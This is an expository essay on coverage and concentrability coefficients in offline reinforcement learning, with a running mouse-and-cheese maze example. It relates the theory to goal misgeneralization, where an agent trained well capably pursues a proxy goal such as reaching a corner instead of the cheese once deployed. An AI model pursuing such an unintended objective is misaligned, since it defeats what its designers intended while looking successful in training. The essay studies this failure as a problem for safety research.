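# Coverage and concentrability coefficients as measures of training diversity

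## What is being measured, and why might it bear on unintended objectives?

In reinforcement learning theory, coverage is the degree to which training data represents the situations that a decision-making rule will encounter in use. The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient, a worst-case ratio between how often the rule visits a situation and how often that situation occurs in the data. Theorists use such coefficients to work out when a learner with enough data will find a good rule.

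A related problem in AI safety is that a system may do well throughout training and then pursue an objective its designers never intended, because training rarely or never put it in situations where the intended and unintended objectives call for different actions. One common suggestion is to train on more diverse environments. Designers who do this need a way to measure diversity, and coverage is an obvious candidate.

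### States, policies and occupancy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent uses rewards to learn how to act. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines this process by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

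A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with the first reward counted in full, the next multiplied by γ, the next by γ², and so on. Learning aims at a policy with the highest expected return. The regret of a policy is the best achievable expected return minus the expected return that the policy achieves. (In work on learning by trial and error, "regret" often means the running total of such shortfalls over the whole course of learning. In what follows it is the shortfall of one finished policy.)

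One more quantity does most of the work in the theory of coverage. The occupancy of a policy, d^π, is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

With γ = 0.9, the state-action pair at the first step gets weight 0.1, the pair at the second step 0.09, and the pair at the third 0.081, and the weights over all steps add up to 1. If the policy visits a pair more than once, the weights for those visits are added together. The expected return is the average reward under the occupancy, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). So for fixed rewards, two policies can differ in expected return only if their occupancies differ.

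An online reinforcement learning agent can try an action to see what happens, but an offline one has only a fixed log of past experience. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials and online education as natural uses of the offline setting, since nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient or a student and careless experiments do harm. Each record in the log contains a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state, and μ denotes the distribution of state-action pairs in the log. If a policy visits a pair that has zero probability under μ, the log holds no direct record of what happens there, and the learner must extrapolate. Coverage, as Jiang and Xie treat it, compares μ with d^π, the distribution of state-action pairs that a policy π visits.

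### Levels

An agent usually trains in more than one environment. Each fully specified environment is called a level, for example one maze with its walls, starting square and contents. A program usually generates the levels at random. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) models a collection of levels as a Markov decision process with an extra variable, the context, which determines everything about the level except the available actions. Training and testing then differ only in the distribution over contexts.

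Occupancy can describe differences between levels if the state includes the level. "Mouse on this square, cheese in the corner" and "mouse on this square, cheese by the far wall" are then different states, and a dataset can contain many examples of the first and none of the second.

The agents in the best-known experiments on unintended objectives learned online, so it is fair to ask why a theory of fixed datasets should concern them. The answer is that an online learner chooses its actions but, as a rule, not its levels. If the designer's generator puts the cheese in the corner 99 times in 100, no amount of exploration inside the mazes will alter that proportion. As far as levels go, the agent is in much the same position as an offline learner. (Training methods that pick new levels according to where the agent does badly are an exception.)

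### Goal misgeneralization

An agent can fail in a new environment because its capabilities don't carry over, like a mouse that gets stuck behind a wall in an unfamiliar maze, or because it capably pursues the wrong goal, like a mouse that runs the maze without a mistake but arrives at the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as the second kind of failure, in which the agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimise a different reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) adds the requirement that the agent still have the capabilities needed for the intended objective, because otherwise one could not tell a wrong objective from a missing skill.

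An agent can learn an unintended goal from its training data even when the designer rewards exactly the right thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this problem, goal misgeneralization, from goal misspecification, in which the developer or user supplies an imperfect stand-in for what they want.

The running example comes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which adapted it from the mazes of Langosco and colleagues. A mouse moves through a maze, and the intended objective gives it a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. On most training levels the cheese is in one particular corner, so a proxy objective that gives a reward of 1 for reaching that corner favours the same behaviour on those levels. A level is distinguishing if a policy that pursues the proxy objective loses reward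 on it under the intended objective. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment. Throughout the example α = 0.01 and β = 1, so the cheese is away from the corner on one training level in a hundred and on every deployment level.

Two simplifications make the arithmetic easier. First, the return on a level is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not, which ignores the discount for a long walk. Second, when the cheese is not in the corner, it never lies on the mouse's path to the corner. (In the real mazes it sometimes does, and such a level does not distinguish the two policies.) The two policies then compare as follows.

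| Policy | Return in training | Regret in training | Return in deployment | Regret in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

In training, a policy that goes to the corner does almost as well as one that goes to the cheese, because it reaches the cheese on 99 levels out of 100. If the corner is easier for the learning algorithm to locate than the cheese, or if the algorithm stops improving once it is within a percentage point of the best possible score, it may well learn the corner policy.

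Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They scale rewards so that every return lies between 0 and 1, and they assume training may output any policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. Suppose that α is no larger than ε. Take a policy that is optimal for the proxy objective on every level but does badly under the intended one on distinguishing levels. It loses nothing on ordinary levels, by definition, and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so the policy's training regret is at most α. This is within ε, so training may output the policy. In deployment it loses more than βC, where C is the loss that defines a distinguishing level; in the mouse's case C can be any number below 1. The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible but not how likely it is, because it doesn't describe which of the policies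 within ε of the best a real algorithm tends to output.

### Why the number of levels is the wrong measure

The simplest way to measure the diversity of training environments is to count them. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) defines environment diversity as the number of unique levels used for training. This number can affect how well agents generalize. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games with procedurally generated levels, and trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted badly on small sets, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

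But the new levels in that experiment came from the same generator as the old ones. A larger sample gives a better picture of the generator's output, but if the generator never puts the cheese outside the corner, the sample won't include any such level. Across a million mazes with different walls and starting squares but the cheese always in the corner, a policy that seeks the cheese and one that seeks the corner take the same route and earn the same reward on every maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse on 100,000 such mazes. The diversity of the mazes taught it to navigate, but when they moved the cheese, it still went to the corner.

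The number of training levels still matters somewhat when α is above zero, because a larger sample is more likely to contain some evidence against the proxy objective. With α = 0.01, a sample of 100 levels has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no distinguishing level, and a sample of 500 has less than a 1 per cent chance. But adding levels does not change the weight of that evidence in the average. A million levels will include about 10,000 with the cheese away from the corner, and the corner policy's training regret will still be 0.01.

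Even when the sample includes a level that can distinguish the two objectives, the data must also record the mouse doing something there that is rewarded differently under each, such as reaching the corner and getting nothing. If the mouse only wandered near the start of that level, every reward it received was zero under both objectives. The states and actions in the data therefore matter, as well as the levels.

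### From a count to a ratio

In the running example, distinguishing levels are a hundred times as common in deployment as in training, and the corner policy's regret is also a hundred times as large (1 in deployment and 0.01 in training). If α were 0, the ratio would be infinite no matter how many levels the designer generated. The ratio between the deployment and training distributions therefore measures a mismatch that the number of levels does not capture.

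A coverage ratio also has the advantage of comparing two distributions without reference to a proxy objective, so a bound on it would apply even to proxies that nobody had thought of. The share α makes sense only relative to a particular proxy, because "go to the corner" and "go to the longest wall" require different behaviour from "go to the cheese" on different levels. A designer who already knew which proxy to fear could simply add levels that penalise it, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume no prior knowledge of the proxy. It remains to be seen whether a coverage ratio can determine how much diversity is enough.

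That depends on what "enough" is supposed to secure. At least three different claims go under the name of ruling out an unintended objective:

1. The policy behaves well in deployment, in the sense that its regret there is small.
2. The intended objective is the only one that fits the training data.
3. The agent has learned the intended objective.

It is easy to slide from one to another, and none of them follows from the rest without further assumptions.

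A policy can behave well in deployment even when the training data leave the intended goal completely ambiguous. If the cheese is in the corner on every level, in both training and deployment, a policy that goes to the corner has no regret anywhere, even though nothing in the data indicates whether the goal is the cheese or the corner.

Conversely, the data can exclude the proxy objective while training still produces a policy that pursues it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. They prove that if the environment is ambiguous and the objectives diverge substantially elsewhere, a training method with no preference among fully capable agents may produce one that goes wrong on new distributions. With α = 0 the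 mouse's training is ambiguous in this sense. With α = 0.01 it is not, because the corner policy is no longer optimal, and enough data would show that reaching the corner sometimes earns no reward. Yet the corner policy remains within 0.01 of the best. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues requires only this near-optimality, which is also all that practical training achieves.

"The only one that fits" also needs qualifying, because doubling every reward changes no policy's rank, so no dataset of behaviour could distinguish the doubled objective from the original. Langosco and colleagues, who borrow the point from research on inferring rewards from observed behaviour, separate this harmless ambiguity from the kind in which two objectives would lead to different actions in some situation missing from the data. Only the second kind matters for the claim about fit.

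The claim about what the agent has learned is the hardest to establish. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour alone, without requiring the agent to represent a goal internally. A mouse that heads for anything yellow will pass every test in which only the cheese is yellow. If deployment contains no other yellow things, its regret there is zero, even though it has not learned to seek cheese. Another mouse might reliably head for cheese but fail in deployment because the mazes there are too large for it. What an agent learns also depends on more than its current data. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that the objects agents pursued on unfamiliar levels varied with how salient a feature was and with what earlier stages of training had rewarded.

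Most theorems about coverage are bounds on regret, so they bear directly on how a policy behaves in deployment. Any conclusion about the policy's objective requires a further argument.

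## What is a concentrability coefficient, and how does it give a guarantee?

The concentrability coefficient of a policy π, written C_π, is the largest ratio between the policy's occupancy and the data distribution at any state-action pair:

C_π = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Suppose a policy spends 20 per cent of its time on a pair that makes up 2 per cent of the data. The ratio there is 10, so C_π is at least 10. A pair the policy never visits has a ratio of 0, by convention even if the data lack it too. If the policy visits a pair that the data lack, the ratio is infinite and so is C_π.

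### Two logs from a forked maze

The mouse's maze can be simplified to a single fork, with one branch leading to the corner and the other leading away from it. As before, the cheese is in the corner on 99 of every 100 training levels. On the rest, it is at the end of the other branch. The episode ends once the mouse has chosen, so the occupancy of a state-action pair is the probability that the mouse meets that situation and makes that choice. The policy to be covered always goes to the cheese.

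The mouse in log A took the corner branch nine times in ten, wherever the cheese was, and the mouse in log B took it every time.

| Cheese | Branch taken | Occupancy of the cheese policy | Share of log A | Ratio for log A | Share of log B | Ratio for log B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | Corner | 0.99 | 0.891 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 1 |
| In the corner | Other | 0 | 0.099 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | Corner | 0 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
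| Elsewhere | Other | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 0 | infinite |

For the cheese policy, C_π is 10 with log A and infinite with log B. For the policy that always goes to the corner, it is 1.11 with log A and 1 with log B. The coefficient can't be smaller than 1, because occupancies and data shares each add up to 1, so the occupancies can't all be smaller than the corresponding data shares. Log B therefore covers the corner policy perfectly but doesn't cover the cheese policy, so it only makes sense to call a dataset well covered for a particular policy.

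Log B also shows what an infinite coefficient means in practice. When the cheese was away from the corner, the mouse went to the corner and earned nothing. The log doesn't record what the other branch would have earned, so a reward of 1 and a reward of 0 fit it equally well. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of such guarantees, makes the strong general claim that consistent policy improvement is impossible with an infinite coefficient without further assumptions. A natural assumption here would be that cheese is worth the same wherever it lies, which may well be true but doesn't come from the data.

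### Carrying an average from the data to the policy

A learner can measure its average error on the data. What matters is its average error on the situations that the policy will meet, and the coefficient connects the two. Let ξ(s, a) be any error that is never negative. Then

E_{d^π}[ξ] ≤ C_π · E_μ[ξ]

where E_{d^π} is the average under the policy's occupancy and E_μ is the average under the data distribution. This is the change-of-measure lemma, and the proof is short. The left side is the sum of d^π(s, a) ξ(s, a) over all pairs. Multiply and divide each term by μ(s, a), so that it becomes μ(s, a) · [d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a)] · ξ(s, a). The ratio in brackets is at most C_π. Because ξ is not negative, putting C_π in place of the ratio can only increase the term, and the sum is then C_π times the average under μ. Pairs with μ(s, a) = 0 cause no trouble if C_π is finite, because the policy never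 visits them.

Suppose that a learner with log A predicts the reward correctly for the first three pairs in the table and is wrong by 1 for the last. Its average error is 0.001 on the log and 0.01 under the cheese policy, exactly ten times as much. The lemma therefore cannot be improved without some knowledge of where the errors fall. Had the learner been wrong about the first pair instead, the factor would have been only 1.11. (If the learner's functions can err only in certain patterns, a smaller ratio may be enough.)

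The guarantee requires nonnegative errors, because positive and negative errors can cancel. An error of +1 on the third pair and −9 on the fourth averages to zero on log A but to −0.09 under the cheese policy. Multiplying log A's average by any coefficient still gives zero, which doesn't bound the size of the error under the policy.

### From Bellman errors to a bound on the return

At a single fork the learner only has to predict an immediate reward, but in a longer maze it must also predict later rewards. The value function of a policy π, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. The learner chooses a function f from a set F of candidates and estimates the policy's true return, J(π), as J_f(π), the average of f over the starting states and the actions that π takes there. Jiang and Xie bound the gap between J_f(π) and J(π) in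 a few steps.

The true value function satisfies the Bellman equation: the value of a pair equals its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next pair. For any other function the two sides may disagree, and the disagreement is the Bellman error:

e(s, a) = f(s, a) − [R(s, a) + γ E f(s′, a′)]

Here R is the reward function, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π takes there. For example, if γ is 0.9, the reward is 0, and f is 0.9 at the current square and 1 at the next, the error is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. If f is only 0.5 at the next square, the error is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

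Now let the agent follow π from the start. Rearranging the definition gives, on average at step t,

E f(sₜ, aₜ) − γ E f(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) = E rₜ + E e(sₜ, aₜ)

Multiply this equation by γᵗ and add up over all steps. On the left, each step's second term cancels the next step's first, and only E f(s₀, a₀) survives, which is the learner's estimate J_f(π). On the right, the rewards add up to the true return, and the errors add up to their average under the occupancy divided by 1 − γ. So

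J_f(π) − J(π) = E_{d^π}[e] / (1 − γ)

This telescoping identity holds exactly for any bounded f, however inaccurate. The estimate's error therefore depends only on the Bellman errors at pairs that the policy visits.

The learner has no sample from d^π, however, only records from μ. Three inequalities bridge the gap:

1. |J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ E_{d^π}|e| / (1 − γ)
2. E_{d^π}|e| ≤ √E_{d^π}[e²]
3. √E_{d^π}[e²] ≤ √(C_π · E_μ[e²])

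The first step ignores any cancellation between positive and negative errors. The second step holds because the average absolute value of a set of numbers never exceeds their root mean square. It introduces the squared error, which standard fitting methods control. The third step applies the change-of-measure lemma to e².

It remains to bound the squared Bellman error on the data. With n records drawn independently from μ, and with two assumptions about F that the next part explains, Jiang and Xie show that a suitable method picks a function whose mean squared Bellman error under μ is at most about V_max² log(|F|/δ)/n. Here V_max is the largest possible return, |F| is the number of candidate functions, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. (Actual logs usually consist of whole trajectories, whose successive records are not independent, and these need a more careful argument.)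 Putting the pieces together, up to a constant factor,

|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ V_max/(1 − γ) · √(C_π log(|F|/δ) / n)

For a fixed accuracy, the number of records needed grows in proportion to C_π. With log A, the guarantee for the cheese policy needs nine times as many records as the same guarantee for the corner policy. The number of candidate functions has less effect, since squaring it at most doubles the records needed. If the reward per step has a fixed limit, lengthening the horizon by raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 100, so keeping the same accuracy takes 10,000 times as many records.

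The bound applies to the estimated return of one policy. If a learner chooses among many policies by comparing their estimated returns, every estimate must be accurate, so the bound must use the largest C_π in the class.

An infinite C_π makes the bound useless, but the estimate may still be good. In log B the uncovered pair has an occupancy of 0.01, so even a complete mistake about its reward changes the cheese policy's estimated return by only 0.01. C_π would also be infinite if the policy spent all its time there. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, reduced the dependence on the single worst pair by using the expected square of a density ratio instead of its maximum. For the cheese policy and log A, the squared ratio averages 1.2 over the data, while the maximum ratio is 10. The average can replace C_π in the bound above.

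That is a gain if the policy will face the same mix of levels as before, but it is less reassuring when levels that are rare in training are common in deployment, as in the running example.

### What the set of candidate functions must contain

The two assumptions about F are realizability and Bellman completeness. Realizability means that F contains the true value function Q^π. If the mouse's candidate functions depend on its position but not on the cheese's, none of them can be right on both kinds of level, and better coverage won't help.

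In ordinary prediction problems, realizability and enough data would be sufficient. Reinforcement learning is harder because the learner never observes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. That side involves an average over next states, but the learner sees only one reward and one next state.

Suppose the mouse goes through a door and finds, with equal chance, a room worth 1 or a room worth 0. With γ = 0.9, going through the door is worth 0.45. The correct function assigns these three values and has no Bellman error. But in any one record the discounted value of the room is either 0.9 or 0, so the correct function appears to be off by 0.45 every time, a squared error of about 0.2. A wrong function might give both rooms the value 0.5 and the door 0.45. Its error at the door is zero, because the discounted value of either room is also 0.45. Inside the rooms it is off by 0.5 each time,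 a squared error of 0.25. If 60 per cent of the records come from the door and 40 per cent from the rooms, the average squared error is 0.12 for the correct function and 0.10 for the wrong one. A learner that minimises this average will choose the wrong function, even with infinite data.

The score includes the random variation in the next state's value, and the amount of variation depends on the function. In ordinary regression the noise is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. The learner could remove the bias by returning to the door and drawing a second room independently, but that requires a simulator. The method that Jiang and Xie analyse instead estimates the noise and subtracts it. For each candidate f, it finds the function in F that best predicts the reward plus f's discounted value at the next state, then subtracts that function's squared error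 from f's. In the example, this gives the correct function a score of 0 and the wrong one a score of 0.10.

The subtraction works only if F contains the best predictor for each candidate f. That predictor is f's Bellman update, the function obtained by putting f into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Bellman completeness is the assumption that the update of every function in F is also in F. The set in the example satisfies this assumption because the update of either function is the correct function.

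A larger set may not be complete. Suppose we add a third function that gives both rooms the value 1. Its update values the door at 0.9 and the rooms at 1 and 0, and no function in the set has those values. Completeness now fails, though the set still contains the right answer. As Chen and Jiang (2019) observe in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, adding functions never harms realizability but can destroy completeness. This makes completeness an awkward assumption for neural networks, because the usual fix for a poor fit is a bigger network.

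The problem is not an artefact of the proof, either. Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy about fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method that repeatedly fits a function to the Bellman update of the previous function. Its estimates can diverge even with infinite data, exact fitting and a one-parameter set of functions that includes the true value function.

Completeness doesn't always have to be assumed separately. Chen and Jiang consider a learner that starts with a set of possible models of the whole environment, including the true one. From this set, the learner can construct value functions and their updates under every model, and these meet both requirements automatically. However, someone must first specify such a set.

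### Trajectories and state-action pairs

A much older method, importance sampling, estimates a policy's return without any value function. It takes each recorded trajectory and weights its return by the ratio between the trajectory's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that collected the data. The environment's own transition probabilities cancel, which leaves a product over the steps:

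weight = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_D(aₜ | sₜ)

where π_D is the policy that collected the data. The weighted average is correct in expectation as long as π_D sometimes takes every action that π takes. But a ratio of up to C_A at each step can become C_A^H over H steps, and Jiang and Xie's bound on the estimation error grows with the square root of that number.

Their example is an environment with one state and two actions. The logged policy picks actions at random with equal probability, and the policy to be evaluated always picks the first. Over 20 steps, the trajectory ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million. But C_π is only 2, because the evaluated policy takes only the first action, which makes up half of the data.

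With 10,000 recorded trajectories, there is a 99 per cent chance that none takes the first action at all 20 steps. If none does, importance sampling gives every trajectory a weight of zero and estimates the return as zero. Otherwise, usually only one trajectory matches, and the estimate is about 105 times too high. Yet the same log contains 200,000 steps, and about 100,000 of them record the result of the first action.

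The Markov property makes those steps usable. Because what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the agent reached it, a learner can combine steps from different trajectories into an estimate for a path that no recorded agent took. Importance sampling doesn't use states this way, but it needs neither realizability nor completeness, and it still works when the agent can observe only part of the state. It is also adequate for small changes of policy, because a ratio of 1.05 per step grows to only 2.7 over 20 steps.

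The saving from state-action coverage also depends on the layout of the environment. In the one-state example, every path runs through the same state, but in a maze that forks 20 times and whose branches never rejoin, only one path leads to each junction. A mouse that turns at random makes the final correct turn of a given route about once in a million runs, so C_π is also about a million.

### Where the coefficient came from

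Early guarantees for approximate dynamic programming, which approximates value functions through repeated Bellman updates, depended on the largest error at any state. Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, objected that this limited their practical use, because most fitting methods minimise an average squared error. A function can have a small average error and still be badly wrong at some states. A guarantee based on average error therefore required a limit on how much time a policy could spend where the fit was bad.

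Munos's first coefficient did this one step at a time. It is the largest ratio between the probability of moving to a state, from any state by any action, and that state's share of the data. Requiring it to be small is a severe condition. With N states and evenly spread data, the coefficient equals N if even one action in one state leads to a single next state with certainty. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, acknowledge that in continuous state spaces the condition rules out environments that are even partly deterministic. Most mazes are deterministic, because a step north leads to the square to the north.

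The next version looked further ahead. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, defines c(m) as the largest ratio between the probability of being in a state after m steps and that state's share of the data, where the agent may follow any sequence of policies. A discounted sum then combines the steps:

C₁ = (1 − γ) Σₘ γᵐ c(m)

A second version, C₂, gives later steps more weight. Munos and Szepesvári call it the discounted-average concentrability coefficient and use it to prove finite-sample bounds. Discounting keeps C₂ finite as long as c(m) grows by less than a factor of 1/γ per step, or about 11 per cent when γ = 0.9.

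Munos uses a chain of N states to show how much this helps. Each action moves the agent left or right with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in place, and the states at the two ends are dead ends. When the data and starting states are spread evenly over the chain, the one-step coefficient is N. But c(m) is at most 1 + 0.9m, because probability can accumulate at an end of the chain only gradually. With γ = 0.9, C₁ is then at most 9.1 for any N.

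Unlike C_π, which concerns one policy, these definitions allow for every sequence of policies. They also compare the data with the agent's position at each step, instead of first averaging that position over time. Averaging alone can make the ratio much smaller. Suppose a mouse runs round a ring of ten squares, always from the same starting square, and the data is spread evenly over the ten. At each step the mouse is on one square with certainty, so the per-step ratio is always 10. Over time, though, it visits all the squares about equally, and with γ = 0.99 the occupancy ratio is only about 1.05.

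The occupancy ratio is older than the per-step definitions. Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, traces a bound of this type to Kakade and Langford's 2002 work on conservative policy iteration, an algorithm that changes its policy in small steps by mixing each new policy with the previous ones. The coefficient in their bound, often called a distribution mismatch coefficient, is the largest ratio of the optimal policy's occupancy of a state to the probability that the algorithm starts a run there. Their algorithm is not offline, because it collects new experience with each policy it tries.

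Scherrer ranked the coefficients that appear in the various bounds and placed this one first. It is finite whenever any of the others is, and in some environments it is finite when they are not. But standard approximate policy iteration, which switches to the new policy outright, has guarantees only in terms of the per-step coefficients. Conservative policy iteration has a guarantee in terms of the better coefficient because it changes the policy gradually, but it may need more iterations. For an error of ε, the number can grow as 1/ε², against log(1/ε) for the standard method. So whether a distribution of experience is diverse enough depends partly on the algorithm that will learn from it.

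Chen and Jiang dropped the discounted sums and instead required a single number C to bound the ratio for every state-action distribution that any policy can produce at any step. Under that condition and completeness, they prove that a number of records proportional to C log(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴) is enough for fitted Q-iteration, an offline method that approximates the optimal value function directly, to find a policy whose regret is at most ε times V_max. This made the theorem easier to state and prove, but kept the strictest part of the early definitions, the requirement that the data cover every policy.

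## What does covering every policy buy, and what does it cost?

A learner that can estimate the return of one policy can also estimate the return of every policy in a class Π and output the one with the highest estimate. Call that policy π̂. Jiang and Xie show that if the set of candidate functions F is realizable and complete for every policy in Π, the regret of π̂ relative to the best policy in Π is, up to a constant factor, at most

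V_max/(1 − γ) · √( max_π C_π · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n )

This bound replaces C_π in the single-policy bound with the largest coefficient in the class and puts the number of policies inside the logarithm. Theorists call it all-policy coverage when that largest coefficient is finite.

### Why the bound contains a maximum

Write π* for the best policy in the class and Ĵ for an estimated return. The regret splits into three parts:

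J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the learner underestimates the best policy, and it is small if the data cover π*. The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate. The last bracket is the amount by which the learner overestimates the policy it chose. That choice depends on random errors in the data, so nobody can know in advance which policy the data must cover, and a guarantee that holds for any outcome has to allow for every policy the learner might choose.

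The learner also tends to choose options whose value it has overestimated. Suppose a mouse can take any of 101 branches. One branch has cheese 60 per cent of the time and appears in the log 10,000 times. The other 100 have cheese 20 per cent of the time and appear once each. About 20 of those single visits will have found cheese, so the learner estimates the value of each of those 20 branches at 1, picks one of them and has a regret of 0.4. The good branch has a coefficient of 1.01, but every other branch has a coefficient of 10,100, which equals the number of records, so the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. If the 10,100 records were split evenly, with 100 for each branch, every coefficient would be 101 and the learner would almost certainly pick the good branch.

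*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) uses a similar example with two options to argue that the requirement is unreasonable. If the good option fills the log, finding it should be easy, but the theorem still demands coverage of the policy that picks the bad one. (A pessimistic learner, which distrusts estimates based on little data, can do without this.)

All-policy coverage also lets a designer change the reward without new exploration. Occupancies don't depend on rewards, so data that cover every policy under one reward function cover every policy under any other. Huang, Chen and Jiang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features*, show that for episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, a learner that knows every policy's occupancy at every step to within ε/(2H) can find a policy within ε of the best for any reward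 function specified later. This doesn't establish whether such data would also expose an agent that had learned the wrong reward.

### A maze that no dataset can cover

In the earlier maze with 20 forks whose branches never rejoin, a mouse that turns at random covers each route with a coefficient of about a million. A log designed for one route could cover it perfectly, but no log can bring the coefficient below about a million for every route at once.

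The proof is a counting argument. Like most of the results below, it compares occupancies with data separately at each step. At the last fork there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, state-action pairs, one for each route. For every pair, some policy reaches it with certainty. The pairs' data shares add up to 1, so at least one pair has a share of 1/2²⁰ or less. The policy that reaches that pair with certainty has a ratio of occupancy to data share of at least 2²⁰.

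Chen and Jiang show that the problem is as hard as the coefficient suggests. In their version of the tree, every route ends in a reward with probability 1/2, except one, where the probability is 1/2 + ε. The candidate functions are realizable and complete, and the logarithm of their number is small (about 14 for a tree of this size). Even if the learner can choose any data distribution or explore as it goes, it needs a number of trials proportional to 2²⁰/ε², because a trial on one route carries no information about the others. For ε = 0.1, that is on the order of a hundred million trials. Chen and Jiang conclude that a small coefficient is an assumption about the environment at least as much as about the data.

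### An environment that a few policies can cover

Some large environments are easier than this. Suppose each step takes the mouse into one of ten rooms, and a program picks the room's wallpaper at random from a million patterns. The environment has ten million possible states, but the mouse's actions affect only which room comes next.

This is a low-rank process. Its transition probabilities have the form

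P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · ψ(s′)

where φ(s, a) and ψ(s′) are lists of k numbers, multiplied entry by entry and added up. The number k is the rank, here at most 10. (Most papers write d, which would be easy to confuse with the occupancy.) For such a process there is always a data distribution that keeps the coefficient of every policy at or below |A|k, where |A| is the number of actions. With ten rooms and four actions that is 40, however many wallpapers there are.

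Jiang and Xie sketch the construction, which has three steps.

1. *Every occupancy is a combination of the same k functions.* To get a policy's probability of being in s′ at the next step, average P(s′ | s, a) over the pairs it may be in now. Since ψ(s′) is the same in every term, the result is θ_π · ψ(s′), where θ_π is the policy's average of φ. Policies differ only in the k numbers in θ_π.

2. *A few policies can stand in for the rest.* Choose k policies whose occupancies are, roughly speaking, as far from redundant as possible. Formally, treat each occupancy as a vector with k entries and choose the k vectors with the largest determinant in absolute value. Every other occupancy is then a weighted sum of these, with weights between −1 and 1. As *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) notes, the choice of the largest determinant guarantees this.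 If some occupancy needed a weight of 1.5 on one of the chosen vectors, putting it in that vector's place would multiply the determinant by 1.5, which contradicts the choice. Such a set is called a barycentric spanner.

3. *Mix them and randomise the actions.* Let the data be an equal mixture of the k chosen policies, so that μ(s) is the average of their occupancies. Any policy's probability of being in s is a sum of the chosen occupancies with weights of at most 1, so it is no more than their plain sum, which is k·μ(s). If the log then picks actions uniformly, each pair has a share of μ(s)/|A|, and the ratio is at most |A|k.

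The tree does not contradict this result, because its rank grows with the number of routes.

The construction shows that good data exist, but choosing the k policies requires knowing their occupancies, which a learner doesn't know at the start. Huang and colleagues give an algorithm that builds such data one time step at a time, given ψ or a set of candidates for it. A small absolute error can make a ratio very inaccurate. If a policy reaches a state with probability 0.001 and the learner estimates zero, the absolute error is tiny, but data based on the estimate may omit the state. In a straightforward analysis, these errors multiply from step to step until they are exponentially large. Huang and colleagues track the two kinds of error separately and show that a polynomial number of trajectories is enough.

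### Coverability

The tree and the ten rooms differ in the best coefficient that any dataset could achieve. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, call this number coverability:

C_cov = min over μ of max over π of C_π

Since the minimum runs over all possible datasets, coverability is a property of the environment and the class of policies. Xie and colleagues also show how to calculate it without searching for the best dataset. At each step, each state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy can reach it. C_cov is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, at the step where that sum is largest.

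The lowest all-policy coefficient a dataset can have is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the highest probability with which any policy reaches each pair. If a dataset has coefficient C, each pair's highest probability is at most C times that pair's share of the data. The shares add up to 1, so the highest probabilities add up to at most C. A dataset that samples each pair in proportion to its highest probability has a coefficient equal to this sum.

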